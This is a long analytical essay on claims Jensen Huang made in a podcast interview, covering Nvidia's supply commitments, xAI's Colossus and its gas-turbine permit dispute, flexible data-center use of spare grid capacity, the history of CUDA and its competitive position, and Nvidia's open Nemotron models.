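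Nvidia has already had a small loss of this kind. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge after the U.S. government restricted exports of the H20, a GPU it had designed for China. The restrictions left it with chips and orders it couldn't use. Its present commitments are far larger. If a fifth of $390 billion in purchases turned out to be worthless, the loss would be $78 billion, about the same as Nvidia's operating income in the very profitable October quarter. It could survive that, but a fall in demand would reduce its earnings at the same time.

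The guarantees add to this risk. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for the Ohio campus, which OpenAI is to lease for 20 years. The guarantee takes effect in stages and shrinks as OpenAI pays. OpenAI would be most likely to miss payments in a slump, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer GPUs and paying for memory it didn't need.

Suppliers bear the risk that the contracts don't cover. A memory factory can run for decades, but nearly all the purchases Nvidia had promised as of July were due by early 2029. TSMC is more exposed if it really has no long-term contract, because it would own any factories left idle. That may make it slower to expand than Nvidia would like. Tom's Hardware reports that before he resigned in November, even Huang had apparently begun to question whether the purchasing strategy was sustainable.

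### Colossus and its four-month build

Chips can also arrive before there is anywhere to put them. SiliconANGLE quotes Huang as saying that land, power and a building shell are "often two to three years out". This is why the industry paid so much attention to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs there in 122 days, by its own count, and then doubled the number in another 92 days.

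Huang praised Elon Musk for asking whether each thing is necessary, has to be done this way and has to take this long. He also praised him for going to wherever a problem is and asking people to show it to him. Fridman had watched Musk go through plugging cables into a rack with an engineer to learn how to make mistakes less likely.

Huang said Musk also "makes it his business that he's the top priority" for every supplier. This is the hardest part for others to copy, because a supplier can put one customer first only by making the others wait. For the same reason, it can't speed up the industry as a whole. Asking why a step takes so long can save time for everybody, and it closely resembles Huang's own "speed of light" test.

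Huang left out two important advantages that xAI had. First, it moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory, so it already had a building. Fitting out a data center in 122 days is impressive, but that isn't directly comparable to building one on an empty field.

The second advantage was temporary power. The first 100,000 GPUs needed about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each including the supporting equipment. The local utility expected to have only about 50 megawatts available that summer. xAI ran the site on trailer-mounted gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection.

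Waiting a year for the grid would have cost about $1.75 billion in lost use. This assumes that each of 100,000 GPUs could earn $2 an hour, a typical rental price at the time, for a total of $4.8 million a day.

### The dispute over the turbines

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis that already had a lot of industrial pollution. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that represents the NAACP, photographed 35 turbines there from the air. Together they could generate about 421 megawatts, and xAI had no air permit for any of them.

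SELC argued that so many turbines amounted to a major source of pollution, for which the federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In June 2025 it notified xAI that the NAACP intended to sue.

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. xAI relied on this exemption and applied in January 2025 for a permit for 15 turbines that would stay longer. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were operating and the others were spares. SELC replied with thermal images from April in which 33 of the 35 appeared to be hot. In July the county granted the permit, which covers 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts and requires pollution controls.

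The opponents have the better legal case. The exemption comes from rules for movable engines, but a group of turbines that powers a building for a year functions as a power plant, even if the turbines are on wheels. The Environmental Protection Agency finalized new standards in January 2026 that also apply to temporary turbines, which makes the county's reading harder to defend.

The evidence on air quality is less clear. The city tested the air at three places in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but the tests were brief and left out ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analyzed satellite data for *Time* magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site had risen 79% since xAI arrived, while the average had risen only 3%. Those figures are consistent with short bursts of pollution from the turbines, but they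 don't distinguish the turbines' pollution from that of other nearby sources or show how many people became ill.

### Colossus since then

The first 150-megawatt grid connection opened in May 2025, and xAI began to remove turbines. The county's permit, which covered 15 turbines, was due to expire on 2 January 2027. SpaceX has owned the site since it bought xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent all the computing capacity of the original Colossus, which xAI had hurried to install for its own models. By then Colossus had more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power.

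xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2, a larger data center nearby. It put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also allowed it to run them temporarily without a permit. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued the following month over the ones that were already running.

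## Using the power grid's idle capacity

xAI ran Colossus on gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Huang argued that most grids have plenty of power to spare nearly all year. At 47:30 in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he said that engineers design the grid for a few extreme days in winter and summer, plus a margin. He estimated that 99% of the time demand is nowhere near that level and is probably around 60% of the peak. Data centers could use the spare capacity and cut back on the rare occasions when everyone else needs it. "I just wanna use their excess," he said.

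Huang called this a "three-way problem" because three groups would have to change:

- *Customers* would stop requiring that a data center never be unavailable. Huang suspected that contract negotiators ask for this without their chief executives knowing, and he said he would talk to all the CEOs.
- *Data centers* would "gracefully degrade". If the grid could supply only 80% of the usual power, the operator would protect the data, move critical work to another site and run the remaining computers more slowly.
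- *Utilities* would sell power with different levels of guarantee. Instead of telling a customer to wait five years for more capacity, a utility could offer less certain power next month at a stated price.

### Peak load and guaranteed power

*Load* is the electricity that customers draw at a given moment, and *peak load* is the highest level it reaches. The *load factor* compares the two:

load factor = average load / peak load

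A town that averages 60 megawatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 60%. Its utility needs enough power plants and lines for the full 100, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

A utility that sells *firm* service must plan to deliver the full amount of power at all times, even at peak demand. With *interruptible* or *non-firm* service, the customer accepts cuts under agreed conditions, usually for a lower price. Factories have bought power this way for decades. One program at Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, limits interruptions to 180 hours a year, according to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues.

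"Six nines" means that a service works 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 31 seconds of outage a year. Huang said cloud companies expect this from utilities, but no ordinary grid connection is that reliable. Even excluding major storms, the average American customer loses power for about two hours a year. Data centers get closer to six nines by adding batteries and generators. AI services still fall far short of it. In 2025, the status pages of the big chatbots typically showed uptime between 99% and 99.9%.

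Huang's proposal would cost a data center very little energy. Suppose a 100-megawatt site drops to 80% for 1% of the year:

- a full year's use is 100 × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours
- the cut is 20 megawatts × 87.6 hours = 1,752 megawatt-hours
- 1,752 ÷ 876,000 = 0.2%

### Checking the 60% and the 99%

Norris and colleagues analyzed nine years of hourly data from the U.S. Energy Information Administration for 22 *balancing authorities*, organizations that each keep supply and demand equal in one area. Together these serve 95% of the country's peak load. Their load factors ranged from 43% to 61% and averaged 53%, so Huang's 60% is near the top of the range, and a typical grid has more unused capacity than he said.

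His 99% figure is also about right. The researchers found that a constant new load equal to a tenth of the national peak would push demand above the seasonal record for an average of 85 hours a year, or about 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, demand was roughly a tenth or more below the record, though people could disagree about whether that is "nowhere near" it.

Unused capacity isn't always available, however. Power companies repair plants and lines in spring and fall, when demand is low. According to PJM (2026), which runs the largest American grid, the nearly constant demand of data centers makes it harder to keep the system reliable in those seasons. Idle plants also tend to cost the most to run, so the extra power may be more expensive and dirtier than average.

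### How a data center cuts back

Slowing GPUs slightly saves a lot of power. If a GPU's clock speed and voltage both fall by 10%, its switching power falls to 0.9³, or about 73%, of its original level, because switching power is proportional to clock speed times voltage squared. The total percentage saving is smaller because memory and other parts still need power.

Operators can also delay work. A training job can save a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of its current state, then stop and resume later from the same point. A three-hour pause makes a 30-day training run 0.4% longer. If the job doesn't need to stop completely, the operator can run it on fewer GPUs.

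Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer won't accept a three-hour delay, but the request can go to another region. The other site needs a copy of the model and some free GPUs. Moving a large training run is much harder, because thousands of GPUs would have to be free in one place.

Batteries and generators let the computers keep running at full speed while the site draws less power from the grid. To replace 20 megawatts for three hours, a battery has to hold 60 megawatt-hours. At $250 a kilowatt-hour, it would cost about $15 million. The Vera Rubin equipment at a 100-megawatt site would cost about $4 billion, so the battery would add less than 0.4% to that cost.

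### Managing power inside the data center

The capacitors in a Vera Rubin rack smooth out the much shorter changes in power demand that occur when the GPUs start or stop calculating together. NVIDIA says the racks store six times as much energy as the previous generation.

The capacitors protect the grid from rapid swings but can't help in a shortage. Running a 2,000-watt GPU for three hours takes 21.6 million joules, 54,000 times what the capacitors store for it.

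Nvidia also recommends reserving less than the maximum power for each rack. For example, a site with 20 megawatts for racks that can each draw up to 200 kilowatts has room for 100 racks if the operator reserves the maximum. Reserving about 154 kilowatts each makes room for 130, which matches the gain of up to 30% that Nvidia claims. All 130 running at maximum power would need 26 megawatts, so software has to limit how much some of them draw. It can also move power between the CPUs, GPUs and switches in a rack, depending on which need it most.

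This applies Huang's argument about the grid to a single building, since both plans avoid reserving capacity for a maximum that rarely occurs. Using both has a drawback, because a site that fills its own spare capacity with more GPUs will run closer to its limit. When the utility asks it to use less power, nearly all of the reduction will come out of useful work.

### How much flexible load would fit

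Norris and colleagues also estimated how much new load the 22 areas could take without exceeding the peaks they had already handled. They added a constant load to every hour of the nine years and counted the energy above the record for that season. The new customers would have to give up that energy. The researchers then adjusted the size of the load until the sacrifice reached a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year:

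| Energy given up | New load | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The spare capacity in the first row is enough for 76 of the gigawatt data centers Huang pictures. The later rows show that this capacity runs out gradually, because each new data center makes cuts more frequent for all flexible customers.

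Dropping to 80%, as in Huang's example, would not be enough to achieve these figures. In an hour when existing customers alone match the record demand, the new load has to fall to zero. A 100-megawatt site that drops to 80 still adds 80 megawatts to the peak, and the utility has to find that capacity. Such hours are rare, and the new load could keep at least half its power in 88% of the hours with a cut. But in 40% of the hours with a cut, it would have to give up more than a quarter of its power. Sites could manage the deepest cuts with batteries or generators, or some could shut down so that others could continue.

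*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) states that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts. In the Duke results for 98 gigawatts, customers lose the equivalent of 44 full hours of power, spread over 177 hours. That is a 25% cut on average, but a site that could never cut more than 25% would fail in the hours that required the deepest cuts.

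The Duke researchers left out the limits of transmission lines and how quickly power plants can change their output, and they warn against treating the totals as accurate estimates. They also left out the reserve capacity that grids keep above their record peaks. Including it would raise the totals, but grids need much of that reserve in case a plant fails.

### What the trials showed

Emerald AI, a startup with Nvidia among its investors, makes software that adjusts a data center's work to the needs of the grid. In May 2025, it tested the software on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Local utilities asked for a three-hour, 25% cut in power use at times of peak demand, with 15 minutes each to ramp down and up. They also didn't want the cluster to catch up afterwards by using more power than it had before the cut.

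Colangelo and colleagues sorted the jobs into four tiers. The strictest allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed average speed to fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. The software then slowed GPUs, paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs. It met the target in both events. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job exceeded its permitted slowdown.

The result is good evidence that software can control a cluster's power accurately. It is weaker evidence of how much slowdown customers would accept, because the researchers chose the tiers in consultation with industry partners, and a job in the loosest tier was allowed to run at half speed. They had also measured beforehand how each job responded to power limits.

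How much power a site can cut also depends on its mix of work. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 machines ran inference that the software wasn't allowed to slow. If all the machines drew the same power, cutting total power by 25% would require cutting the other 18 machines' power by 44%. The Duke study cites an estimate that inference accounts for 60% of the energy a model uses. Some inference, such as overnight document processing, can wait, but a site that mainly serves live users has much less to cut.

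*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the next, harder trial, which ran for five days on 96 newer GPUs in London. The software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish, and some requests came without warning. It met all of its power targets, of which there were more than 200. In one test based on a 2019 lightning strike, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others it held cuts of 10% to 40% for between two and ten hours, while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed. But the whole cluster used 130 kilowatts, probably less than one Vera Rubin rack, and it ran no live chatbot.

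The same team tested moving inference between two Oracle sites, in Virginia and Chicago, with 80 GPUs each. They limited the power of the Virginia GPUs for three hours, and software sent about a tenth of the requests to Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first token, a delay too short to notice. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the researchers call them live traffic. Chicago also had spare GPUs, which it might not have on a busy day.

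Fridman asked Huang how hard it would be to engineer a data center like this. Huang replied, "As soon as you could specify, you could engineer it." The trials support him on a small scale. A gigawatt site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical equipment, and none of these trials tested that.

### Local lines and long emergencies

A grid with enough power plants may still have an overloaded line or substation near the data center. The Duke study doesn't account for this because it adds up demand over whole regions. Flexible service can help here too, if the site cuts back whenever the local line is full. But the share of hours with cuts would then depend on that line and could be far more than 1%.

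Even a flexible site needs a physical connection to the grid. Norris and colleagues cite delivery times of two to five years for transformers in 2024 and nearly three years for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023. Huang's offer of power "next month" is realistic only where most of the equipment is already in place.

Cuts lasted about two hours on average in the Duke results, but some emergencies last for days. In February 2021, a winter storm forced the Texas grid operator to cut off customers for almost three days. A battery built to last three hours would run out on the first morning. The site could still run more slowly, and a 20% cut for 72 hours would reduce its yearly output by only 0.16%. Moving work to another site would be less reliable, because that site would have to be far enough away that the same storm didn't strain its grid too.

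### Idle chips and dirty generators

Idling a data center's chips wastes far more money than it saves in electricity. If the $4 billion of equipment at a 100-megawatt site lasts five years, it costs $800 million a year, so losing 0.2% of a year's output wastes $1.6 million. The electricity saved is worth about $140,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. This helps explain why data centers have rarely joined programs that pay electricity users to use less power. Norris and colleagues found that the payments have usually been too small, and that operators also fear penalties for breaking their promises to customers.

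Connecting to the grid earlier is worth much more than the output lost to power cuts. A site that gives up 0.2% of its output every year for 20 years loses 4% of one year's output, or about 15 days. If accepting cuts lets it open even a month sooner, it gains more output than it loses. It could open years sooner, since some utilities have reported waits of seven to ten years for a connection.

Diesel generators are the easiest way for data centers to cut their grid use without slowing the computers, and many data centers already have them. Federal limits allow older designs to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. Generating all 1,752 megawatt-hours in the example with them would release up to 11 metric tons a year. That is far less than opponents estimated for the turbines at Colossus. But the engines would often run on hot afternoons, when smog forms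 most easily, and every data center in the area might start them at once. Engines with modern exhaust treatment emit about a tenth as much. Utilities could also require data centers to use batteries or slower computing for planned cuts and save the diesels for blackouts.

Data centers can also destabilize the grid by switching to their own generators without warning. On 22 July 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts did this after a routine disturbance on a transmission line, according to PJM (2026). It was the largest such event in PJM's history, and it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. When that much demand disappears, power plants suddenly produce too much power. A flexible data center therefore has to cut back at an agreed rate when asked, and otherwise stay connected through minor faults. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability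 Requirements*, reports that in November PJM and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, submitted separate proposals on this problem to federal regulators.

### Who pays for the grid

Households have already paid for much of the capacity that Huang calls excess. Norris and colleagues argue that flexible data centers could lower household bills by spreading the fixed costs of plants and lines over more electricity. Bills would fall only if the data centers paid a reasonable share. Commonwealth Edison, a utility in Illinois, reported that large customers had paid 8.2% of the cost of connecting them, and its customers in general paid the rest.

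The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, says it told PJM in December 2025 to offer several kinds of service to data centers beside power plants. According to Mondaq, customers who choose non-firm service don't pay for generating capacity because PJM doesn't have to plan any for them. That is fair as long as PJM actually cuts them off in a shortage. But they still use the transmission lines, and FERC Commissioner Chang called for a minimum charge to cover that use, according to Certrec.

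PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and Certrec reports that its auction for 2027/2028 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability. A grid with low average use can still have too few power plants to meet peak demand. This shortage makes Huang's proposal more useful, because a new data center would add to the gap if it had firm service but not if it could drop its grid use to zero.

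### Rules and contracts by December 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, and in doing so to consider new services for flexible customers. FERC wrote that services should reflect the "operational reality" that some customers can limit their use, according to Van Ness Feldman. Large customers would also have to make a minimum payment toward transmission costs and provide financial security for that payment, White & Case reports. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM still didn't settle who pays for network upgrades, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

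Latitude Media reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed letting customers who accept power cuts move to the front of the line, with studies finished in as little as 60 days. FERC did not go that far and left the timetable to the grid operators.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has come closest to what Huang asked for. Its process for large connections is designed to reach decisions within 90 days. In June, FERC approved the pool's plan to give large customers non-firm service for up to seven years while it upgrades the network, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

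PJM had less success. It proposed letting data centers connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, ruling that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). So the obstacle was partly legal, which Huang's list of customers, data centers and utilities leaves out. On 16 November PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants in a single one-year review, while some other operators' filings concentrated on flexible demand (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

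A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency before it has to black out homes.

Some data center operators have signed contracts to cut their power use. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. Google had already postponed less urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas have gone further, because they can stop at any time without upsetting customers. One company cut its power use by as much as 95% at peak times and in one month earned more from these cuts than from mining Bitcoin.

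## CUDA, open models and Nvidia's hold on developers

When Fridman asked what protects Nvidia from competitors, Huang said the company's "single most important property" was the installed base of CUDA, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. The installed base is all the machines already in use that can run software written for CUDA.

### From drawing pixels to running other programs

Huang said Nvidia started as an accelerator company. An accelerator does one kind of work much faster than a general processor. The drawback is that a narrow product has a small market, and a small market can't pay for much research. A fully general chip, on the other hand, would lose its speed advantage. Huang said the term "accelerated computing" deliberately joins two ideas that pull against each other, and that Nvidia had to widen what its chips could do one step at a time:

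- *Programmable shaders.* Early graphics chips offered a fixed menu of effects. A shader is a small program that the chip runs for every pixel, and from 2001 game developers could write their own for Nvidia's GeForce 3.
- *32-bit arithmetic.* Earlier chips often stored each color as one of 256 levels. If those levels run from 0 to 1, the smallest step is about 0.004, so adding 0.001 changes nothing. The GeForce FX, which Nvidia announced in 2002, could use 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits.
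- *Cg.* This programming language, also from 2002, let people write shaders in a style close to C, which most programmers already knew.
- *CUDA.* Nvidia announced it in November 2006 and released the programming tools the next year.

Huang said the 32-bit numbers on Nvidia's GPUs complied with the IEEE standard that ordinary processors follow, and that this was how researchers discovered the company. The format did match the standard, but the GPUs didn't follow all of its rounding rules until 2010.

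Before CUDA, scientists had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on GPUs. They stored their numbers as an image, wrote a shader to color it and read the answer from the pixels. Ian Buck, now an Nvidia vice president, developed a language at Stanford that did this translation automatically. Nvidia then hired him to work on CUDA.

With CUDA, a programmer writes an ordinary function, without having to think about pixels, and tells the GPU how many copies to run. To add two lists of a million numbers, the programmer asks for a million copies, called threads. Each thread has its own number, so thread 5,000 adds the 5,000th pair.

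### Putting CUDA on every gaming card

A new platform needs software to attract users and users to attract developers. Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce cards a year, so Huang decided to put CUDA on all of them, "whether customers use it or not". Nvidia also taught classes, helped produce textbooks and promoted CUDA at universities. Huang said many researchers were gamers who built their own PCs and found CUDA on cards they already had.

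Huang said CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%, and that gamers wouldn't pay extra for something they didn't use. For every $100 of sales:

- costs before CUDA were $65, leaving $35
- costs with CUDA were $65 × 1.5 = $97.50, leaving $2.50

The $2.50 would have had to pay for all of Nvidia's research, salaries and offices. So Huang's figures fit together, and they support his statement that CUDA consumed the company's gross profit. They don't fit Nvidia's annual reports:

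| Fiscal year ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | $3.1 billion | 42% | $0.55 billion | $0.45 billion profit |
| January 2008 | $4.1 billion | 46% | $0.69 billion | $0.80 billion profit |
| January 2009 | $3.4 billion | 34% | $0.86 billion | $0.03 billion loss |
| January 2010 | $3.3 billion | 35% | $0.91 billion | $0.07 billion loss |

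Nvidia's gross margin rose in the first full year after CUDA's launch, when costs were $54 for every $100 of sales. If CUDA had increased those costs by half, as Huang's figure implies, they would have been $36 without it, for a margin of 64%. Nvidia didn't reach that margin in any full year until more than a decade later. Huang may have been thinking of the extra silicon on particular chips, but his figure can't be right for the whole company.

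The 35% margin dates from 2009 and 2010, and CUDA was at most one of several causes. In July 2008 Nvidia took a $196 million charge for faulty laptop chips, which accounts for about six points of that year's fall in the margin. Nvidia was also cutting prices to compete with AMD, and then the financial crisis reduced demand for PCs. CUDA's cost is easier to see in research spending, which rose from 17% of sales to 27% in two years, though Nvidia was also developing phone chips at the time.

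Huang's account of the share price has similar problems. He said Nvidia was worth perhaps $6 billion to $8 billion before CUDA and fell to about $1.5 billion. Based on its share price, the company was worth around $12 billion when it announced CUDA, more than $20 billion in October 2007 and about $3 billion at its low in November 2008. The shares lost about 30% in one day in July 2008, after Nvidia disclosed the faulty chips and weak sales. The Nasdaq index fell by more than half between its 2007 peak and that November, so most technology companies were losing value too. Nvidia had been worth $1.5 billion or less in late 2002, four years before CUDA, and Huang may have conflated the two slumps.

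CUDA was an expensive bet that Huang said took a decade to pay off. That is about right for data centers, where Nvidia's annual sales first passed $1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2018.

The bet's most famous result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, on two GeForce gaming cards in less than a week. Its error rate in a competition was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry, and many researchers switched to deep learning as a result. Nvidia couldn't have planned this, but the researchers could buy the cards in a shop and program them for something other than games.

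### Why the installed base matters so much to Huang

Huang argued that developers choose a platform because they want their software to reach many people. More software attracts more buyers, which gives other developers more reason to choose the same platform. He said that "install base defines an architecture" and that everything else is secondary.

Huang's example was x86, the family of processor designs that Intel began in 1978. Engineers have criticized it for decades as awkward. In the 1980s and 1990s, several companies designed cleaner processors with simpler instructions, an approach called RISC. Huang said these designs "largely failed", despite the talent behind them, because computers and software were already built for x86.

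Huang thinks CUDA's lead is also stronger because Nvidia releases a new system every year, so developers wait six months on average for the next one, and because developers trust Nvidia to maintain CUDA "for as long as they shall live". He said a rival "GUDA or TUDA" wouldn't make any difference. He credited CUDA's success to 43,000 employees and several million developers, and said a program written for it can reach a few hundred million computers.

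The x86 example supports Huang's argument less than he suggested. Arm, which began as a RISC design in the 1980s, is now in nearly every smartphone and in Nvidia's own Vera CPU. It succeeded first in phones, where low power use mattered more than compatibility with PC software. Starting in 2020, Apple moved its Macs from x86 to Arm, using a program that translated old software automatically. A large installed base therefore gives much weaker protection when a new market has different needs, or when one company controls both the hardware and the software. Huang told Stratechery that some customers are happy with Arm, while others, particularly large businesses, have x86 software they don't want to move.

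Huang also mentioned OpenCL, a competing platform released after CUDA. It ran on chips from AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, so it could reach at least as many machines. CUDA still won, which suggests the number of machines wasn't decisive by itself. Nvidia had better tools and spent years writing libraries, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Those libraries are a large part of what a competitor has to reproduce.

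The few hundred million computers are mostly PCs. They matter to a student or a game developer, but a company that serves a trillion-parameter model cares about the GPUs it can rent in data centers. Nvidia also doesn't support old chips indefinitely. CUDA 13, released in 2025, can't build programs for most GPUs designed before 2018.

### Customers who can do without CUDA

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta, and describe a model in a few lines of Python. PyTorch then calls Nvidia's libraries to do the arithmetic. If another chip has libraries that do the same jobs, much of the developer's code can stay the same. AMD's equivalent of CUDA, ROCm, works this way, and Google has its own software for TPUs.

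Changing platforms is most attractive to the largest buyers. Suppose a rival's equipment does the same work for 20% less. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $2 billion, while 200 engineers to make the change, at $500,000 each, would cost $100 million. A startup that spends $1 million would save $200,000, which wouldn't pay for one of those engineers.

Large buyers have already turned to chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Amazon built a huge cluster of its Trainium chips for Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs as well. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, so a leading AI developer uses three kinds of chip. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

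Nvidia's high margin makes these projects easier to justify. Nvidia spends about $25 to make a product it sells for $100. A customer could spend twice as much to make an equally fast chip and still pay half Nvidia's price, not counting design costs.

The price of the chips is only part of the cost of a data center, however. Huang told Stratechery that a gigawatt AI factory costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $15 billion to $17 billion is for land, power and the building. Taking the midpoints, the computing equipment costs $39 billion out of $55 billion. If a rival's equipment costs half as much:

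- total cost = $16 billion + $19.5 billion = $35.5 billion
- $35.5 billion ÷ $55 billion = 65%

Leaving out running costs, the rival equipment has to generate at least 65% as many tokens from the same gigawatt to match Nvidia's cost per token. Even if it were free, it would have to generate 29% as many. An owner who is short of power and can sell every token would want much more than 65%, because sales would fall in proportion to tokens.

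This is close to Huang's own reply. When Stratechery asked why anyone competes with Nvidia if power limits the number of tokens, he said, "It's going to be hard." He pointed out that even Groq's chips couldn't produce the results he wanted until Nvidia paired them with Vera Rubin. That argument relies on efficiency, so it would be just as strong if CUDA had no installed base.

Huang gave Fridman another reply that does depend on CUDA. Nvidia's architecture is in every major cloud, as well as in cars, robots and company data centers, so developers can move their software without rewriting it. CUDA is also flexible enough to run new kinds of models, whereas a chip designed for today's models may not suit later ones. That risk is serious for a small chip company but less so for Google, which develops its models and TPUs together.

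### AI that rewrites code for other chips

Agents that can program may weaken CUDA's hold on smaller customers. Suppose moving the startup's software takes one engineer a year and costs $500,000. If the move saves $200,000 a year, the startup needs two and a half years to recover the cost. If an agent does nine tenths of the work, the cost falls to $50,000 and the startup recovers it in three months.

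Porting CUDA code suits AI unusually well because an agent can run the original and new versions on the same inputs, compare the results and keep fixing the new one. In January 2026 a programmer reported that Claude Code had moved the CUDA part of a chess program to ROCm in about half an hour. One person's report is weak evidence, but programming agents have improved a great deal since then.

Making the new version fast is harder. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's main data center GPUs use groups of 64. A program written around groups of 32 may leave half of each AMD group idle or give wrong answers. The best code also depends on how much fast memory each chip has and how its parts share data. An agent can test thousands of variations, but it needs access to the rival's chips, and someone has to maintain the new version.

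Nvidia can use the same agents to improve its own libraries, which would help it keep its lead in speed but wouldn't make switching difficult again. I think this is the most serious long-term threat to Huang's argument, because the "mountain of software" he described protects Nvidia only while switching is difficult.

### Sales and margins in late 2026

None of these threats had visibly hurt Nvidia by December. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the companies running Vera Rubin racks, although Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips. A cloud company needs GPUs for customers whose software runs on CUDA, even if it uses other chips for its own models.

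The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center sales in the quarter to July, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of its data center business came from other customers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while total data center sales grew 18%. That implies growth of about 25% among the other customers, who include newer cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses.

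One would expect this if the largest buyers were shifting some of their work to their own chips. But one quarter is a short time, and the two groups overlap, since Microsoft also rents a lot of capacity from the newer cloud companies. Those other customers make Nvidia less dependent on the companies most able to leave.

Huang told Fridman that Nvidia was "increasing share" in AI computing. Whether that is true depends on whether share is measured by revenue or by computing capacity. Nvidia's share of revenue is higher, because it charges much more for its chips than they cost to produce and Google doesn't sell itself TPUs at a market price. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia accounted for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest, so a substantial amount of AI runs without CUDA.

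Nvidia's forecasts suggest it doesn't expect to lose ground soon. In August it said it expected capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. At the time it forecast that its own sales would grow about 70% in the next fiscal year, and it has since raised that to about 75%. Capital spending includes buildings and power equipment, so comparing the two growth rates is only a rough guide.

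Gross margin is a better sign of competition, since a company usually has to cut prices when customers can easily switch. NVIDIA reported 74.8% for the October quarter, down from 75.0% in the previous quarter but up from 73.4% a year earlier. The company had told investors to expect 74%, which was below analysts' forecasts, and had warned that memory costs would reduce margins, according to S&P Global (2026). Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) described the pressure on margins as temporary. The pressure therefore came mainly from suppliers, and these figures show no sign of a price war with AMD or Google.

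But the steady margin doesn't prove that CUDA keeps customers loyal. Nvidia told investors in August that supply was limiting its growth. During a shortage, buyers take whatever chips are available, and a weaker competitor can sell everything it makes without forcing the leader to lower its prices. The value of CUDA will be much easier to judge when customers can buy as many AMD or Google chips as they want.

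### Why Nvidia gives models away

Nvidia also develops AI models called Nemotron, which anyone can download. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, is a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters. Many developers of "open" models publish only the parameters, but Huang said that Nvidia had also released the training data and an account of how it made the model, so other researchers can study the process as well as use the model.

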